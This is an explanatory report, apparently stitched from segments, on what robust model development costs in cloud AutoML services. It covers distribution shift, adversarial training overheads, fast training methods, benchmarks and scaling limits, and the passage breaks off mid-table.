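# The cost of robust AI development and what would lead large cloud firms to require it

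## How cloud firms build models automatically, and what robustness means

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that chooses and tunes a machine-learning model for the user. The user supplies past cases, usually as a table, and says which column to predict. The software tries many models and returns the one that scores best. Chris Thornton, Frank Hutter and two colleagues introduced an early system, Auto-WEKA, in 2013, according to *A Look at Cloud-based Automated Machine Learning Services*, a survey on the blog cloud4scieng. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have since turned the idea into cloud products, which a firm with no data scientists on staff can use to build a model that scores loan applications.

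Robustness is how well a model keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data, whether accidentally or deliberately. The automatic services mostly choose models for their accuracy on data similar to the training data, so a model can score very well and still fail when the applicants change or someone tampers with the inputs. Making a model more robust takes extra computing, testing and staff time, and sometimes reduces its accuracy somewhat. Whether the added expense is large depends on the current cost of building a model, which is surprisingly low.

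The word "provider" has two meanings here. The cloud provider is the firm that sells the model-building service. In the EU's AI Act, "provider" means whoever puts an AI system on the market under their own name, which for a loan model is usually the lender. In that case, the lender is both the system provider and the cloud firm's customer.

### One build, from table to decision

Suppose a lender has a table of 150,000 past loans, one per row, with 50 columns. Those dimensions come from a loan-default example in a software blog post, Barking Iguana's *When to Use SageMaker Autopilot for Tabular Classification*. The last column records whether the borrower defaulted, and the others give details such as the borrower's income, occupation and debts. Suppose also that one in ten borrowers defaulted.

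The lender uploads the table and marks the last column as the target. The service works out which columns hold numbers, dates or categories, handles missing entries and converts everything into a form a model can use. It also holds some rows back from training. SageMaker Autopilot, the AutoML engine of Amazon Web Services (AWS), can train on 80% of the rows and keep 20% for validation, according to AWS's *Metrics and validation*. Customers can instead supply a separate validation set. When cloud4scieng tried Google's service in 2021, the default was 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for a final test.

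The service then searches among candidates, each of which is a type of model together with its settings, such as 500 decision trees with at most six questions each. Microsoft's *What is automated machine learning (AutoML)?* explains that the service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, runs many candidates in parallel, scores each on the metric the customer wants to optimise, and stops at the limits set for the experiment. With neural networks, the search can also cover how many layers the network has and how they connect. This is called neural architecture search, and it is a step in the default workflow that Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Tabular Workflows pricing* describes.

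A candidate may do well on one set of held-back rows by luck. Autopilot therefore uses cross-validation: it splits the training rows into equal parts, or folds, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats until every fold has served as the test. AWS says this adds 20% to training time on average. In the mode that combines several models, a further model takes the candidates' predictions on the folds they did not train on and learns how much weight to give each candidate. The lender gets the candidate or combination with the best validation score. Barking Iguana estimates that a search in this mode takes 10 to 60 minutes, compared with weeks for a model that a specialist tunes by hand.

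The score itself deserves a closer look. Amazon's default for a yes-or-no question is F1, which combines two ratios. Precision is the share of flagged loans that really default. Recall is the share of defaults that the model flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The lender's 30,000 validation rows include 3,000 defaults. A model that flags 2,500 loans, 2,000 of them correctly, has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.73. Its accuracy, the share of all rows it classifies correctly, is 95%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that flagged no loans would be right on 90% of the same rows.

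To use the model, the lender either runs applications through it in batches or deploys it to an endpoint, a server that stays on and processes each application as it arrives. A careful lender would also monitor the model by comparing new applications and eventual repayments with the training table. The earlier steps work without monitoring, so a customer can easily skip it.

### How a model with a high score can fail

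The 95% holds for loans like those in the table. AWS says cross-validation shows how a model will do on unseen data "if the validation dataset is drawn from the same population". Folds protect the lender from an unlucky split, but not from a table whose borrowers, as a group, no longer resemble the people who are applying.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Suppose 95% of the borrowers in the table were employees and 5% were self-employed, and the model is right about 96% of the employees and 76% of the self-employed. Its validation accuracy is then 0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 76%, or 95%. If the lender then signs up a broker who serves freelancers, and half of all applicants are now self-employed, accuracy falls to 86%, although the model has not changed. If one applicant in ten still defaults, approving everyone would be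 more accurate, at 90%.

In that example, only the mix of applicants changed. The link between inputs and outcomes can also change, as when interest rates rise and borrowers start to default at debt levels they used to manage easily. This is harder to notice because the applications look the same and the defaults take months or years to appear.

A different problem is the adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. Much of the research uses images, where the change can be too faint for a person to see. On a loan application, a broker might report an income of $39,800 as $40,100 after finding through repeated tries that the model is more likely to approve applicants at $40,000.

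A test for this needs a perturbation budget, the largest change that it allows. The lender might allow 5% on stated income and three months on time in the current job, but nothing on credit history, which comes from a bureau and which the applicant cannot edit. Write f for the model, x for an application, y for its true outcome and B for the set of allowed changes. Then:

- Clean accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y.
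- Robust accuracy is the probability that f(x + δ) = y for every change δ in B.

Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the budget always allows making no change. The validation score doesn't show how much lower it is. Suppose the lender's model has a clean accuracy of 95%, but an allowed change could flip the right answer on 6,000 of the 30,000 validation rows. Its robust accuracy is then 75%. Testers can rarely try every δ, so they report accuracy under a particular attack, and a stronger attack may lower it. The best-known way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and trains the model on them.

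Preparing for one of these failures does not prepare a lender for the other. For example, Autopilot lets a lender use its most recent year of loans as the validation set. This would give the lender some idea of how well the model performs as times change, but not of how well it performs when a broker is dishonest.

### What Amazon, Google and Microsoft optimise and check

All three services rank candidate models by a single metric, and none of the default metrics measures robustness. AWS's *AutoMLJobObjective* lists F1 as the default for yes-or-no questions on tables, accuracy for questions with three or more possible answers, and mean squared error for predicting a quantity. Customers can choose among 17 metrics, all computed on unaltered validation data.

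For yes-or-no questions, Google's search by default maximises the area under the ROC curve on the validation set, according to Google Cloud's *Class AutoMLTabularTrainingJob (2.0.0)*. For the lender, this area is the chance that the model rates a randomly drawn defaulter as riskier than a randomly drawn borrower who repaid. Azure's Python library defaults to plain accuracy for classification, and a model that flags nobody scores 90% on that measure. Microsoft's *Run an Automated Machine Learning experiment* describes the choice of metric as one of the most important settings. The worked example in Microsoft's *Train a classification model with no-code AutoML*, which predicts whether a bank's clients will take up a term deposit, uses a weighted area under the ROC curve instead of accuracy.

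Other checks exist, but the customer has to ask for them. Microsoft's *Evaluate automated machine learning experiment results* explains that an Azure customer can generate a "Responsible AI dashboard" for the winning model, with explanations, fairness comparisons and an analysis of its errors. In the Azure China edition of that guide, Microsoft recommends reading several results together to find errors "that an aggregate score might hide". The dashboard could well reveal the lender's weak 76% on self-employed borrowers, which would be a warning of trouble under a shift. It does not replace testing the model with an attack, and Microsoft lists no attack among its components.

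Amazon's counterpart was Clarify, which AWS's *Fairness, model explainability and bias detection with SageMaker Clarify* describes as a separate job that the customer configures to compute bias measures and explanations. Amazon had Model Monitor for drift, the gradual movement of live data away from the training data. Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, and AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* announces the same for Model Monitor. The trade outlet IT Brief New Zealand counted both among nine SageMaker features moving to "maintenance", which AWS defines as a status in which existing customers can keep using a product but it gains no new functions.

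Amazon points customers to open-source code that they install, adapt and run in their own accounts. AWS tells them to compute the standard bias formulas themselves. Google is making a similar change to explanations. Google Cloud will shut down Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2027 and suggests two open-source methods, SHAP and LIME, in its place. Bias measures and explanations are closely related to robustness tests, though distinct from them. At two of the three providers, they are changing from product features into work for the customer's own programmers. A lender that chose a no-code service because it has no programmers would struggle to do that work.

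Amazon still offers what it calls a robustness check for language models. Its fmeval library can test whether a model's output stays consistent when a prompt changes in wording but not in meaning. AWS names no equivalent for the models that Autopilot builds from tables.

A customer who installs the drift code still has decisions to make. AWS warns that models can degrade silently in production, and one of its examples is loan officers finding applications that should have been flagged. By default, its code for batch predictions sends an alert when more than 30% of the columns have drifted. One of the measures in the code, the population stability index, adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) over the categories in a column. For the lender whose share of self-employed applicants rose from 5% to 50%, the index for the occupation column is about 1.3, and credit analysts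 commonly treat anything above 0.25 as a major shift. But the lender's data has 50 columns, so the default alert would not go off unless at least 15 others drifted too.

A lighter version of the code alerts when 5% of columns have drifted, which for this table means three, or sooner if the customer has listed occupation as a critical column. Another alarm tracks prediction quality and by default goes off when accuracy is below 80% or F1 is below 0.70. The fall from 95% to 86% would not set off the accuracy alarm, and F1 can't be calculated until repayment records are available. A lender can adjust all these thresholds, but would have to know its own data well to do so sensibly. Even then, a drift monitor is a poor defence against manipulation, since a few doctored applications hardly change a column's average.

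### Which automatic services remain

Large pre-trained models have mostly replaced AutoML for text and video. Google Cloud ended AutoML Text in June 2025 and AutoML Video a month later, and directs former users to its Gemini models, which they can prompt or fine-tune on their own examples. Amazon's Autopilot now fine-tunes language models as well, but instead of comparing candidates, it trains the one model the customer picked to reduce a default measure of prediction error. Amazon has also closed Fraud Detector, a more specialised product, to new customers (AWS, 2025).

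Google and AWS still offer tools that build models from tables automatically. Google's list of retirements includes older versions of its tabular service but not the current one. Neither Autopilot nor Canvas, the no-code product that runs on top of it, appears in AWS's *Services in Sunset* or among the SageMaker features that IT Brief New Zealand named. But the providers are focusing on other products. Google is folding its machine-learning platform, Vertex AI, into what it now calls Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Between mid-July and mid-September 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* recorded dozens of changes to generative models, agents and security tools, and none to AutoML.

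AI agents are starting to do some of the same work. Amazon sells a Data Agent that helps users explore data and develop models in a coding notebook for $0.04 per credit, according to *Amazon SageMaker Pricing* by the cost-management firm Finout. A simple request uses less than one credit. Such an agent writes code rather than following a fixed search routine, so it could add a robustness test, but the user would have to ask for one.

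### What one ordinary build costs

Amazon and Google both charge for machine time. AWS charges $1.90 for each hour a user is logged in, plus the hours of the machines that train the model, according to its *Amazon SageMaker Canvas pricing*. AWS's *Billing and cost in SageMaker Canvas* lists a further charge for 100 GB of storage, which continues while the application is stopped. Google's basic rate for training on tables is $21.252 an hour, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform pricing*. The fuller workflow, which includes architecture search, also has separate charges for preparing the data.

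The lender's table has 7.5 million cells. In an example from AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Canvas announces new pricing for training tabular models* (2024), 3 million cells take up 16 MB, so the lender's file would be about 40 MB. Amazon estimates that training on a file under 100 MB costs $2.30 to $9.20. The minimum was $30 before the 2024 pricing change. Google's nearest worked example is a 110 MB file that trains for one hour, with 48 minutes spent on the search and 12 on the final model.

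| Item | Amazon Canvas | Google Tabular Workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | $0 | $5.00 |
| Search and training | $2.30 to $9.20 | $24.03 |
| Ten hours logged in | $19.00 | none listed |
| Total | $21.30 to $28.20 | $29.03 |

The ten hours are an assumption, though AWS uses the same figure in one of its examples. Google gives a total of $27.03 for its build, but the listed items add up to $29.03. A fair baseline for one ordinary build is therefore about $30, of which $2 to $24 pays for search and training. Only that part of the cost rises when a method makes training slower.

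Bills can run higher. In another AWS example, training on a 150 MB file takes ten machine hours and costs $36.72, about three times what AWS's own table of estimates suggests for a file of that size. Adding 40 hours logged in brings the month's bill to $112.72. Jobs can also run past their time limits. In 2021, cloud4scieng gave a job one hour on Google's service and it took two. More recently, a user complained in *Outdated Tutorial*, a post on Google's developer forum, that jobs with a one-hour budget stayed in tuning for more than six hours. Data size affects the bill most, and Google's example with 1.84 TB of data costs $1,544.

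Image models, the subject of much of the research on adversarial examples, are also cheap to build. Amazon estimates that training one on 50,000 pictures costs $5.19.

Running the model may cost the lender far more than building it. Amazon charges nothing extra for scoring batches of up to 5 GB with a tabular model, but an endpoint that runs continuously costs about $298 a month, ten times the price of the build, at the $0.408 an hour that AWS quotes for a machine that serves predictions. Google Cloud also bills for every deployed model, even one that makes no predictions. The $30 build price excludes these running costs, drift monitoring, any robustness testing and the wages for those ten hours of work.

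## What training against manipulated inputs costs in computing and accuracy

Adversarial training needs new adversarial examples at every step. Finding them takes the same kind of computation as training itself, so total computing time can increase several-fold. The model also tends to be less accurate on unmodified inputs.

Researchers have mostly measured the extra computing and lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. They train models on 50,000 of the photographs and test them on the other 10,000. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the usual perturbation budget is a change of up to 8 in each value, which a person can hardly see.

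These images are very different from a table of loans, but the extra computing is calculated the same way for any neural network. The calculation does not apply to decision trees, which automatic services often choose for tables. The attack follows the slope of the model's loss, but a tree's output changes in jumps, so there is no slope to follow and trees need other methods.

### One training step, in order

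A network's behaviour depends on its weights, written θ. The loss, L, measures how far a prediction is from the truth, and ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in B of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

As before, x is an input, y is its true label, and B is the set of changes the perturbation budget allows. The inner maximum stands for the attacker, who picks the most harmful change, and the outer minimum stands for the developer.

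Nobody can find the exact inner maximum for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a search in K small steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten steps that each move a pixel value by 2. With those settings, the basic procedure for one batch of images is:

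1. The software adds a small random change to each image.
2. A forward pass runs the changed images through the network and computes the loss.
3. A backward pass works back through the network to find, for every pixel, whether a higher or a lower value would increase the loss.
4. The software moves each pixel value by 2 in the harmful direction. If the total change to a pixel now exceeds 8, the software trims it back to 8.
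5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has made K moves.
6. It runs the final images through the network once more, forwards and backwards, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

Ordinary training uses only step 6, on the original images. A pixel value that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108, and the attack could reach either limit in about four moves. The remaining moves still help the attack because the most harmful direction for one pixel depends on how the other pixels have changed.

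### How many times more computing

Forward and backward passes account for nearly all the computing. An ordinary training step needs one of each. Every attack step adds one more of each, as Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, point out. An attack of K steps therefore multiplies the computing by

K + 1

At the common setting of K = 10, that is 11 times.

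This count is somewhat too high. A backward pass in ordinary training costs about twice as much as a forward pass. During the attack, however, the software needs slopes only for the pixels and not for the weights, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this halves the cost of the backward pass. If one forward pass is the unit, an ordinary step costs 3 and an attack step costs 2. The multiplier becomes

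(2K + 3) / 3

or 7.7 for ten steps. Their own recipe comes to 9, because it uses a loss called TRADES, which compares the model's outputs on the original and the altered image and needs extra passes to do so.

Timed runs mostly match the lower count. Gupta, Dube and Verma trained two networks with and without manipulated inputs on the same pair of graphics processors (GPUs) in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*. *Adversaries With Incentives* (2024) gives timings for ResNet-18, a small and widely used image network, with a seven-step attack. The highest ratio comes from earlier work quoted by Zhan, Wang and Xiong in *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU*. In the table, an epoch is one pass through the training data.

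| Source | Network | Attack steps | Ordinary | Adversarial | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversaries With Incentives* | ResNet-18 | 7 | 17.5 s per epoch | 85 s per epoch | 4.9 |
| Gupta and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 10 | 1.1 hours | 6.8 hours | 6.2 |
| Gupta and colleagues | WideResNet-28x10 | 10 | 2.2 hours | 14.7 hours | 6.7 |
| Zhan and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | probably 10 | 3.88 hours | 45.22 hours | 11.7 |

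The number of passes predicts running time only roughly, because hardware and code also affect it. Zhan and colleagues found that when a powerful GPU attacks a small model, much of the time goes to fixed overhead, such as launching operations and allocating memory. With four powerful GPUs and a ResNet-18, attacking six batches at once took about as long as attacking one.

### The claim of 100 to 1000 times

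Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) give a much larger figure in their survey for managers, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They write that robust training "can easily be 100 times to over 1000 times as expensive computationally", and attribute the figure to the 2018 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues that made PGD training the standard method.

The formula does not support an overhead of 100 or 1000 times. By the simple count, those figures would need attacks of 99 and 999 steps, while published recipes for CIFAR-10 mostly use 7 or 10. Gupta and colleagues used 40 steps on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which gives an overhead of 41 times by the simple count and 28 by the finer one. Raff and colleagues add that regular retraining amplifies the computing required. Retraining does raise the total, but it multiplies the computing for ordinary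 training by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

Training can take more than 1000 times the usual computation if a developer who wants the most robust model possible also uses a much bigger network and far more data. The record run by Bartoldson and colleagues took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A forward pass through WideResNet-28-10, a mid-sized network, takes 10.5 billion operations by Debenedetti and colleagues' count, so 100 ordinary epochs on CIFAR-10 take about 1.6 × 10¹⁷. The record run used over 6,000 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the larger network and hundreds of millions of extra images, and very little from the attack.

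Amazon's $5.19 estimate for an image model assumes 50,000 pictures, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. If the customer's price rose in line with computing, an overhead of 6.5 times would make it $34, and 11 times would make it $57. The range given by Raff and colleagues would make it $519 to $5,190. For a single model of ordinary size, $34 and $57 fit the evidence much better. A service that trained every candidate model in its search this way would incur the overhead for each one.

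### Cheaper attacks

Several methods reduce the overhead, and the simplest is to start the attacks late. Gupta and colleagues found that the finished model treats adversarial examples made early in training, when the weights are still far from their final values, almost like ordinary images, so the computing used to make them was largely wasted. They trained on unmodified images until the loss levelled off, then switched to adversarial examples. For the larger network, this cut training from 14.7 hours to 7.8 and raised robust accuracy from 48.5% to 49.7%. Adding a rule for stopping early cut training to 4.1 hours, less than twice the 2.2 hours of a full ordinary run. Switching too late lowered both clean and robust accuracy. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on several datasets and networks and reports smaller savings, of 8% to 25%.

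Cutting the attack to a single large step, known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), saves more computing. With K = 1, adversarial training takes twice the computing of ordinary training by the simple count and 1.7 times by the finer one. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that a single step from a random starting point could match PGD, and described the result as "no more costly than standard training in practice". Even one attack step adds passes, so this holds only if the developer also trains for fewer epochs or speeds up the run in some other way.

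Other methods reuse gradients. One backward pass can compute the gradients for both the pixels and the weights. "Free" adversarial training replays each batch several times in a row, and each replay updates the weights and improves the attack for the next replay. If the developer replays each batch eight times and cuts the number of epochs to an eighth, the total number of passes is the same as in ordinary training. According to Gupta and colleagues, the method's inventors reported a sevenfold saving over PGD on CIFAR-10, but a badly chosen setting sharply lowers clean accuracy, and finding a good one may take several runs.

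Zhan and colleagues instead use idle hardware. Their method attacks several batches at once and then updates the weights one batch at a time, so some of the adversarial examples are slightly out of date when the model trains on them. On CIFAR-10, this cut PGD training of a ResNet-18 from 162 minutes to 47, and robust accuracy stayed at about 47%.

They also tested it on tables, using a small neural network. Training time fell from 29 minutes to 11 on Jannis, a dataset with 59 columns and about 54,000 training rows, and from 120 minutes to 68 on CoverType, which has about 372,000 rows. Accuracy changed by at most slightly more than one percentage point. The single-step methods were unsuitable here because they assume a separate limit on each input value, while research on tables commonly limits the combined size of all the changes.

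### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can fail suddenly. In catastrophic overfitting, robust accuracy collapses to almost zero partway through training while clean accuracy stays high.

A single large step finds the worst change only if the loss rises in a roughly straight line across the whole budget. During training, the model can develop a loss surface that curves so sharply around each image that the single step produces a harmless change. The training loss is then low, but a multi-step attack, which recomputes its direction at each step, still finds changes that fool the model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and improving fast adversarial training*, identified this local curvature as the main reason for the failure. They reproduced the collapse in a network with just one layer and a few filters, and showed that even one filter could create the curvature.

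The remedy, GradAlign, penalises the model when the slope of the loss differs between two points within the perturbation budget. It works, but it takes about three times as long as plain single-step training, which cancels much of the time saved by using a single step.

An automatic service could easily miss the collapse, because a search that ranks candidates by accuracy or F1 on unmodified data would not detect it and might well rank a collapsed model higher. Anyone using these methods has to run a multi-step attack on held-out data during training, which adds computation for testing.

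### The FastAT Benchmark

Comparing these methods used to be difficult because each paper had its own network, training schedule and data. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, April 2026) rebuilt more than 20 of them in one codebase. On CIFAR-10, every method trains a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with the same optimiser and batch size and no outside data. Each result is the average of three runs with different random seeds. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

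| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 s |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 6,954 s |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 2,937 s |
| GAT | 85.1% | 49.2% | 2,876 s |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 s |
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 s |
| "Free" training | 75.2% | 44.3% | 1,979 s |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.5% | 48.6% | 1,824 s |

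Weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights during training, adds about 1% to PGD's training time and 6 points to its robust accuracy. LIET, a single-step method, comes within half a point of that result in 37% of the time. Pan and Yao also helped invent LIET, which is a reason for some caution, but they have published the code, so anyone can rerun the comparison.

The faster methods vary more from run to run. ELLE averaged 32.5% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. It looks very much as if one of three runs collapsed, since two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those figures. A developer who has to train three models to be sure of getting a good one loses most of the benefit of a fast method. LIET's standard deviation was only 0.15 points.

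The rankings change on harder datasets. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of pictures as CIFAR-10 but sorts them into 100 classes. On it, LIET nearly matches averaged PGD on robust accuracy (26.6% against 26.9%) but is 7 points behind on clean accuracy (50.5% against 57.6%). GAT, which looks like the best compromise on CIFAR-10, is about 5 points less robust than averaged PGD on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 200 classes, GAT's robust accuracy is 11.3%, against 19.8% for averaged PGD. An automatic service therefore could not simply take the best method on one dataset and make it the default for all customers.

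The choice of attack also affects measured accuracy. SSAT, another single-step method, keeps 51.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack but only 38.3% under AutoAttack. A vendor who reported only the PGD result would make the model look much safer than it is.

### What ordinary training achieves, and the loss of clean accuracy

Pan and Yao did not include ordinary training, so the baseline here comes from another paper, *Adversaries With Incentives*. In that paper, a ResNet-18 with ordinary training reached 93.1% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With adversarial training, the same network reached 79.8% and 45.5%. Those runs lasted 50 epochs, half as many as in the benchmark, and a longer ordinary run would probably add one or two percentage points of clean accuracy.

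Based on the benchmark's times, 1,200 seconds is a reasonable estimate for ordinary training on its hardware. Plain FGSM took 1,996 seconds and needs about 5 units of computing for every 3 in ordinary training, which implies about 1,200 seconds. Dividing the 6,954 seconds for PGD by the measured ratios of 4.9 to 6.7 gives between 1,040 and 1,420 seconds.

| Training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Time | Time relative to ordinary |
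|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.0% | about 1,200 s | 1 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 s | 2.2 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 s | 5.9 |

At Amazon's price for 50,000 pictures, the extra computing would come to about $6 for LIET and $25 for averaged PGD. The loss of 11 to 12 points of clean accuracy is more serious. The ordinary model gets 7 in 100 unmodified pictures wrong, while the robust ones get 18 or 19 wrong, and users face those errors even if no one ever attacks. Whether the added robustness is worth the extra errors depends on how often attacks happen and how much damage they do.

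One explanation for the loss of accuracy, which Wang and colleagues take from earlier work by Andrew Ilyas and others, is that data contain patterns that predict the answer well but that a tiny change can erase or fake. Ordinary training uses every pattern that helps. Adversarial training makes the model rely less on the fragile ones, so it loses some of their predictive value. In lending, the exact income on an application may be informative, but if a broker can adjust it by 5%, a robust model has to rely on it less, even for honest applicants.

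The size of the loss depends on the data. On GTSRB, a set of German road sign images, adversarial training lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 96.6% to 90.9%, about 6 points instead of 13. The loss also depends on what the developer assumes about the attacker. Standard adversarial training defends against an attacker who wants any error, whereas a dishonest broker wants approvals, not wrongful refusals.

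*Adversaries With Incentives* tested adversarial training tailored to the attacker's motives. In one experiment, the attacker gained only from confusing unlike things, such as an animal with a vehicle. Training for that attacker gave 85.1% clean accuracy and 73.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 79.8% and 67.4% for standard adversarial training. When the attacker instead gained from confusing similar things, such as cats and dogs, tailored training did not improve clean accuracy. Tailored training also leaves the model more exposed if the guess about motives is wrong. Against an attacker who wanted any error, the model from the first experiment had 33.4% accuracy, compared with 45.5% for standard training.

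A developer with a very large budget can recover most of the lost accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy, which is about the same clean accuracy as the ordinary ResNet-18. The best ordinary models now reach close to 100% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so some loss remains.

### Why more computing buys less robustness

In ordinary training, more computing has been a dependable way to improve a model. Debenedetti and colleagues examined whether this works for robustness by training 320 models on CIFAR-10, which took more than ten thousand GPU hours. They varied the size of the network, the number of attack steps, the loss and the amount of data, and fitted a curve through the best result at each level of computing:

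robust accuracy = C × (computing)^0.01

With an exponent that small, using ten times as much computing multiplies robust accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise a model from 60% to 61.4%. The electricity bill, which grew with an exponent of 0.95, would be about nine times higher.

The curve may be too pessimistic. The team's best model reached 60.1% robust accuracy, and when they followed a published recipe with a reported 63.6%, they got 59.9%. They also used at most one million artificial images, and found that robustness grew faster with computing when they added such images.

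Bartoldson and colleagues went much further in that direction, with up to 500 million training samples, nearly all of them pictures from image generators. They modelled the loss as

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of weights in the network and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E does not shrink, and it sets a limit that no amount of computing can pass. Their fitted curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy, even with perfect artificial images.

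The previous record holder used a network that was too large for its computing budget. By balancing network size and data better, the team matched its robustness with 20% less computing. With the same computing, they beat it by about one point using a network less than a third of the size. They reached their record of 73.7% by using more computing. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times the 10²¹ mentioned earlier, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end GPUs.

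Part of the limit comes from the test itself. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 altered test images that the best model got wrong, and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the object named in the label. Some had become blurs, and others looked like a different animal. Excluding these images, which are not a fair test, raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. This estimate is rough because there were only three human judges, all from the research team, but it fits the predicted plateau well.

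Robust training is also harder because the model has to be right about every altered version of a picture within the budget, and it needs more examples than an ordinary model to learn where the boundaries between classes lie.

Later work has mostly supported the view that scale alone is an inefficient way to improve robustness. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times the data reduced the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, and ten times the model size reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more images. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 models on adversarial examples helped against changes in structure but not against changes in colour, so a customer who pays for one kind of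 robustness may not get the others.

The record scores may also overstate how robust the models are. Pan and Yao warn that some of the hundreds of millions of generated images may closely resemble the test images. They banned outside data from their benchmark partly for this reason, so its best score of 50.5% is a better guide than 73.7% to what a customer with only their own pictures could expect from a small network.

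### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing language model on a customer's examples. The model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, and the software can make small changes to these numbers, as it does to the pixel values of images. Counting passes the same way gives a first estimate of the overhead. If fine-tuning updates all the weights, a ten-step attack makes it take 7.7 times as much computing, the same as with images.

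Many customers use a cheaper form called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. An ordinary step then takes about 2 units instead of 3, because the software needs very few slopes for weights. The attack steps still take 2 units each, so the multiplier goes back up to K + 1, or 11 for ten steps. A job that ordinarily costs $50 in computing would cost about $550.

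Training on actual rewritten text takes more computing because the software has to try many wordings, each of which requires at least one forward pass. With 300 trials per example, a full fine-tuning step takes 303 units instead of 3, or 101 times as much. This is the only case here where an attack on a model of ordinary size reaches the range that Raff and colleagues gave. A developer can reduce the computing by saving the rewritten texts and reusing them. If three epochs share one search, the overhead falls to about 34 times, although texts that fooled the model at the start may no longer fool it by the end.

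These multipliers are based on pass counts, and for images the measured times were usually somewhat lower. The multipliers also don't measure how much robustness the extra computing provides. Bartoldson and colleagues see the lack of a strong defence even for CIFAR-10 as a sign that making large general-purpose models robust may be impractical or even impossible.

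## What it costs to prepare a model for changed data

A lender's applicants change all the time, even if nobody attacks its model for years. Preparing the model for those changes is a separate expense from adversarial training. It takes little extra computing and need not reduce accuracy on familiar data. The larger expense is labelled examples from the new conditions, which for a lender are loans that people have already repaid or failed to repay.

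### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that score about equally well on held-back data. Some of those models may cope with a shift in the data that makes others fail, and a developer cannot tell which from the validation score alone.

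The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a patient stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.4 and D = 5, so the two cases look the same in the early data. But a patient infects three others in the first case and two in the second, so the forecasts soon diverge. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of values that fit the early data equally well but led to predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

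Something similar could happen with loans. If time in the current job and time at the current address rise together in the old data, a model can rely on either. The choice matters when the applicants include freelancers who have lived in one place for years but have no employer.

For their main image experiment, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a mid-sized network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger collection. They then tested every copy on altered pictures and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

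| Test pictures | ResNet-50: average accuracy | Standard deviation | BiT: average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

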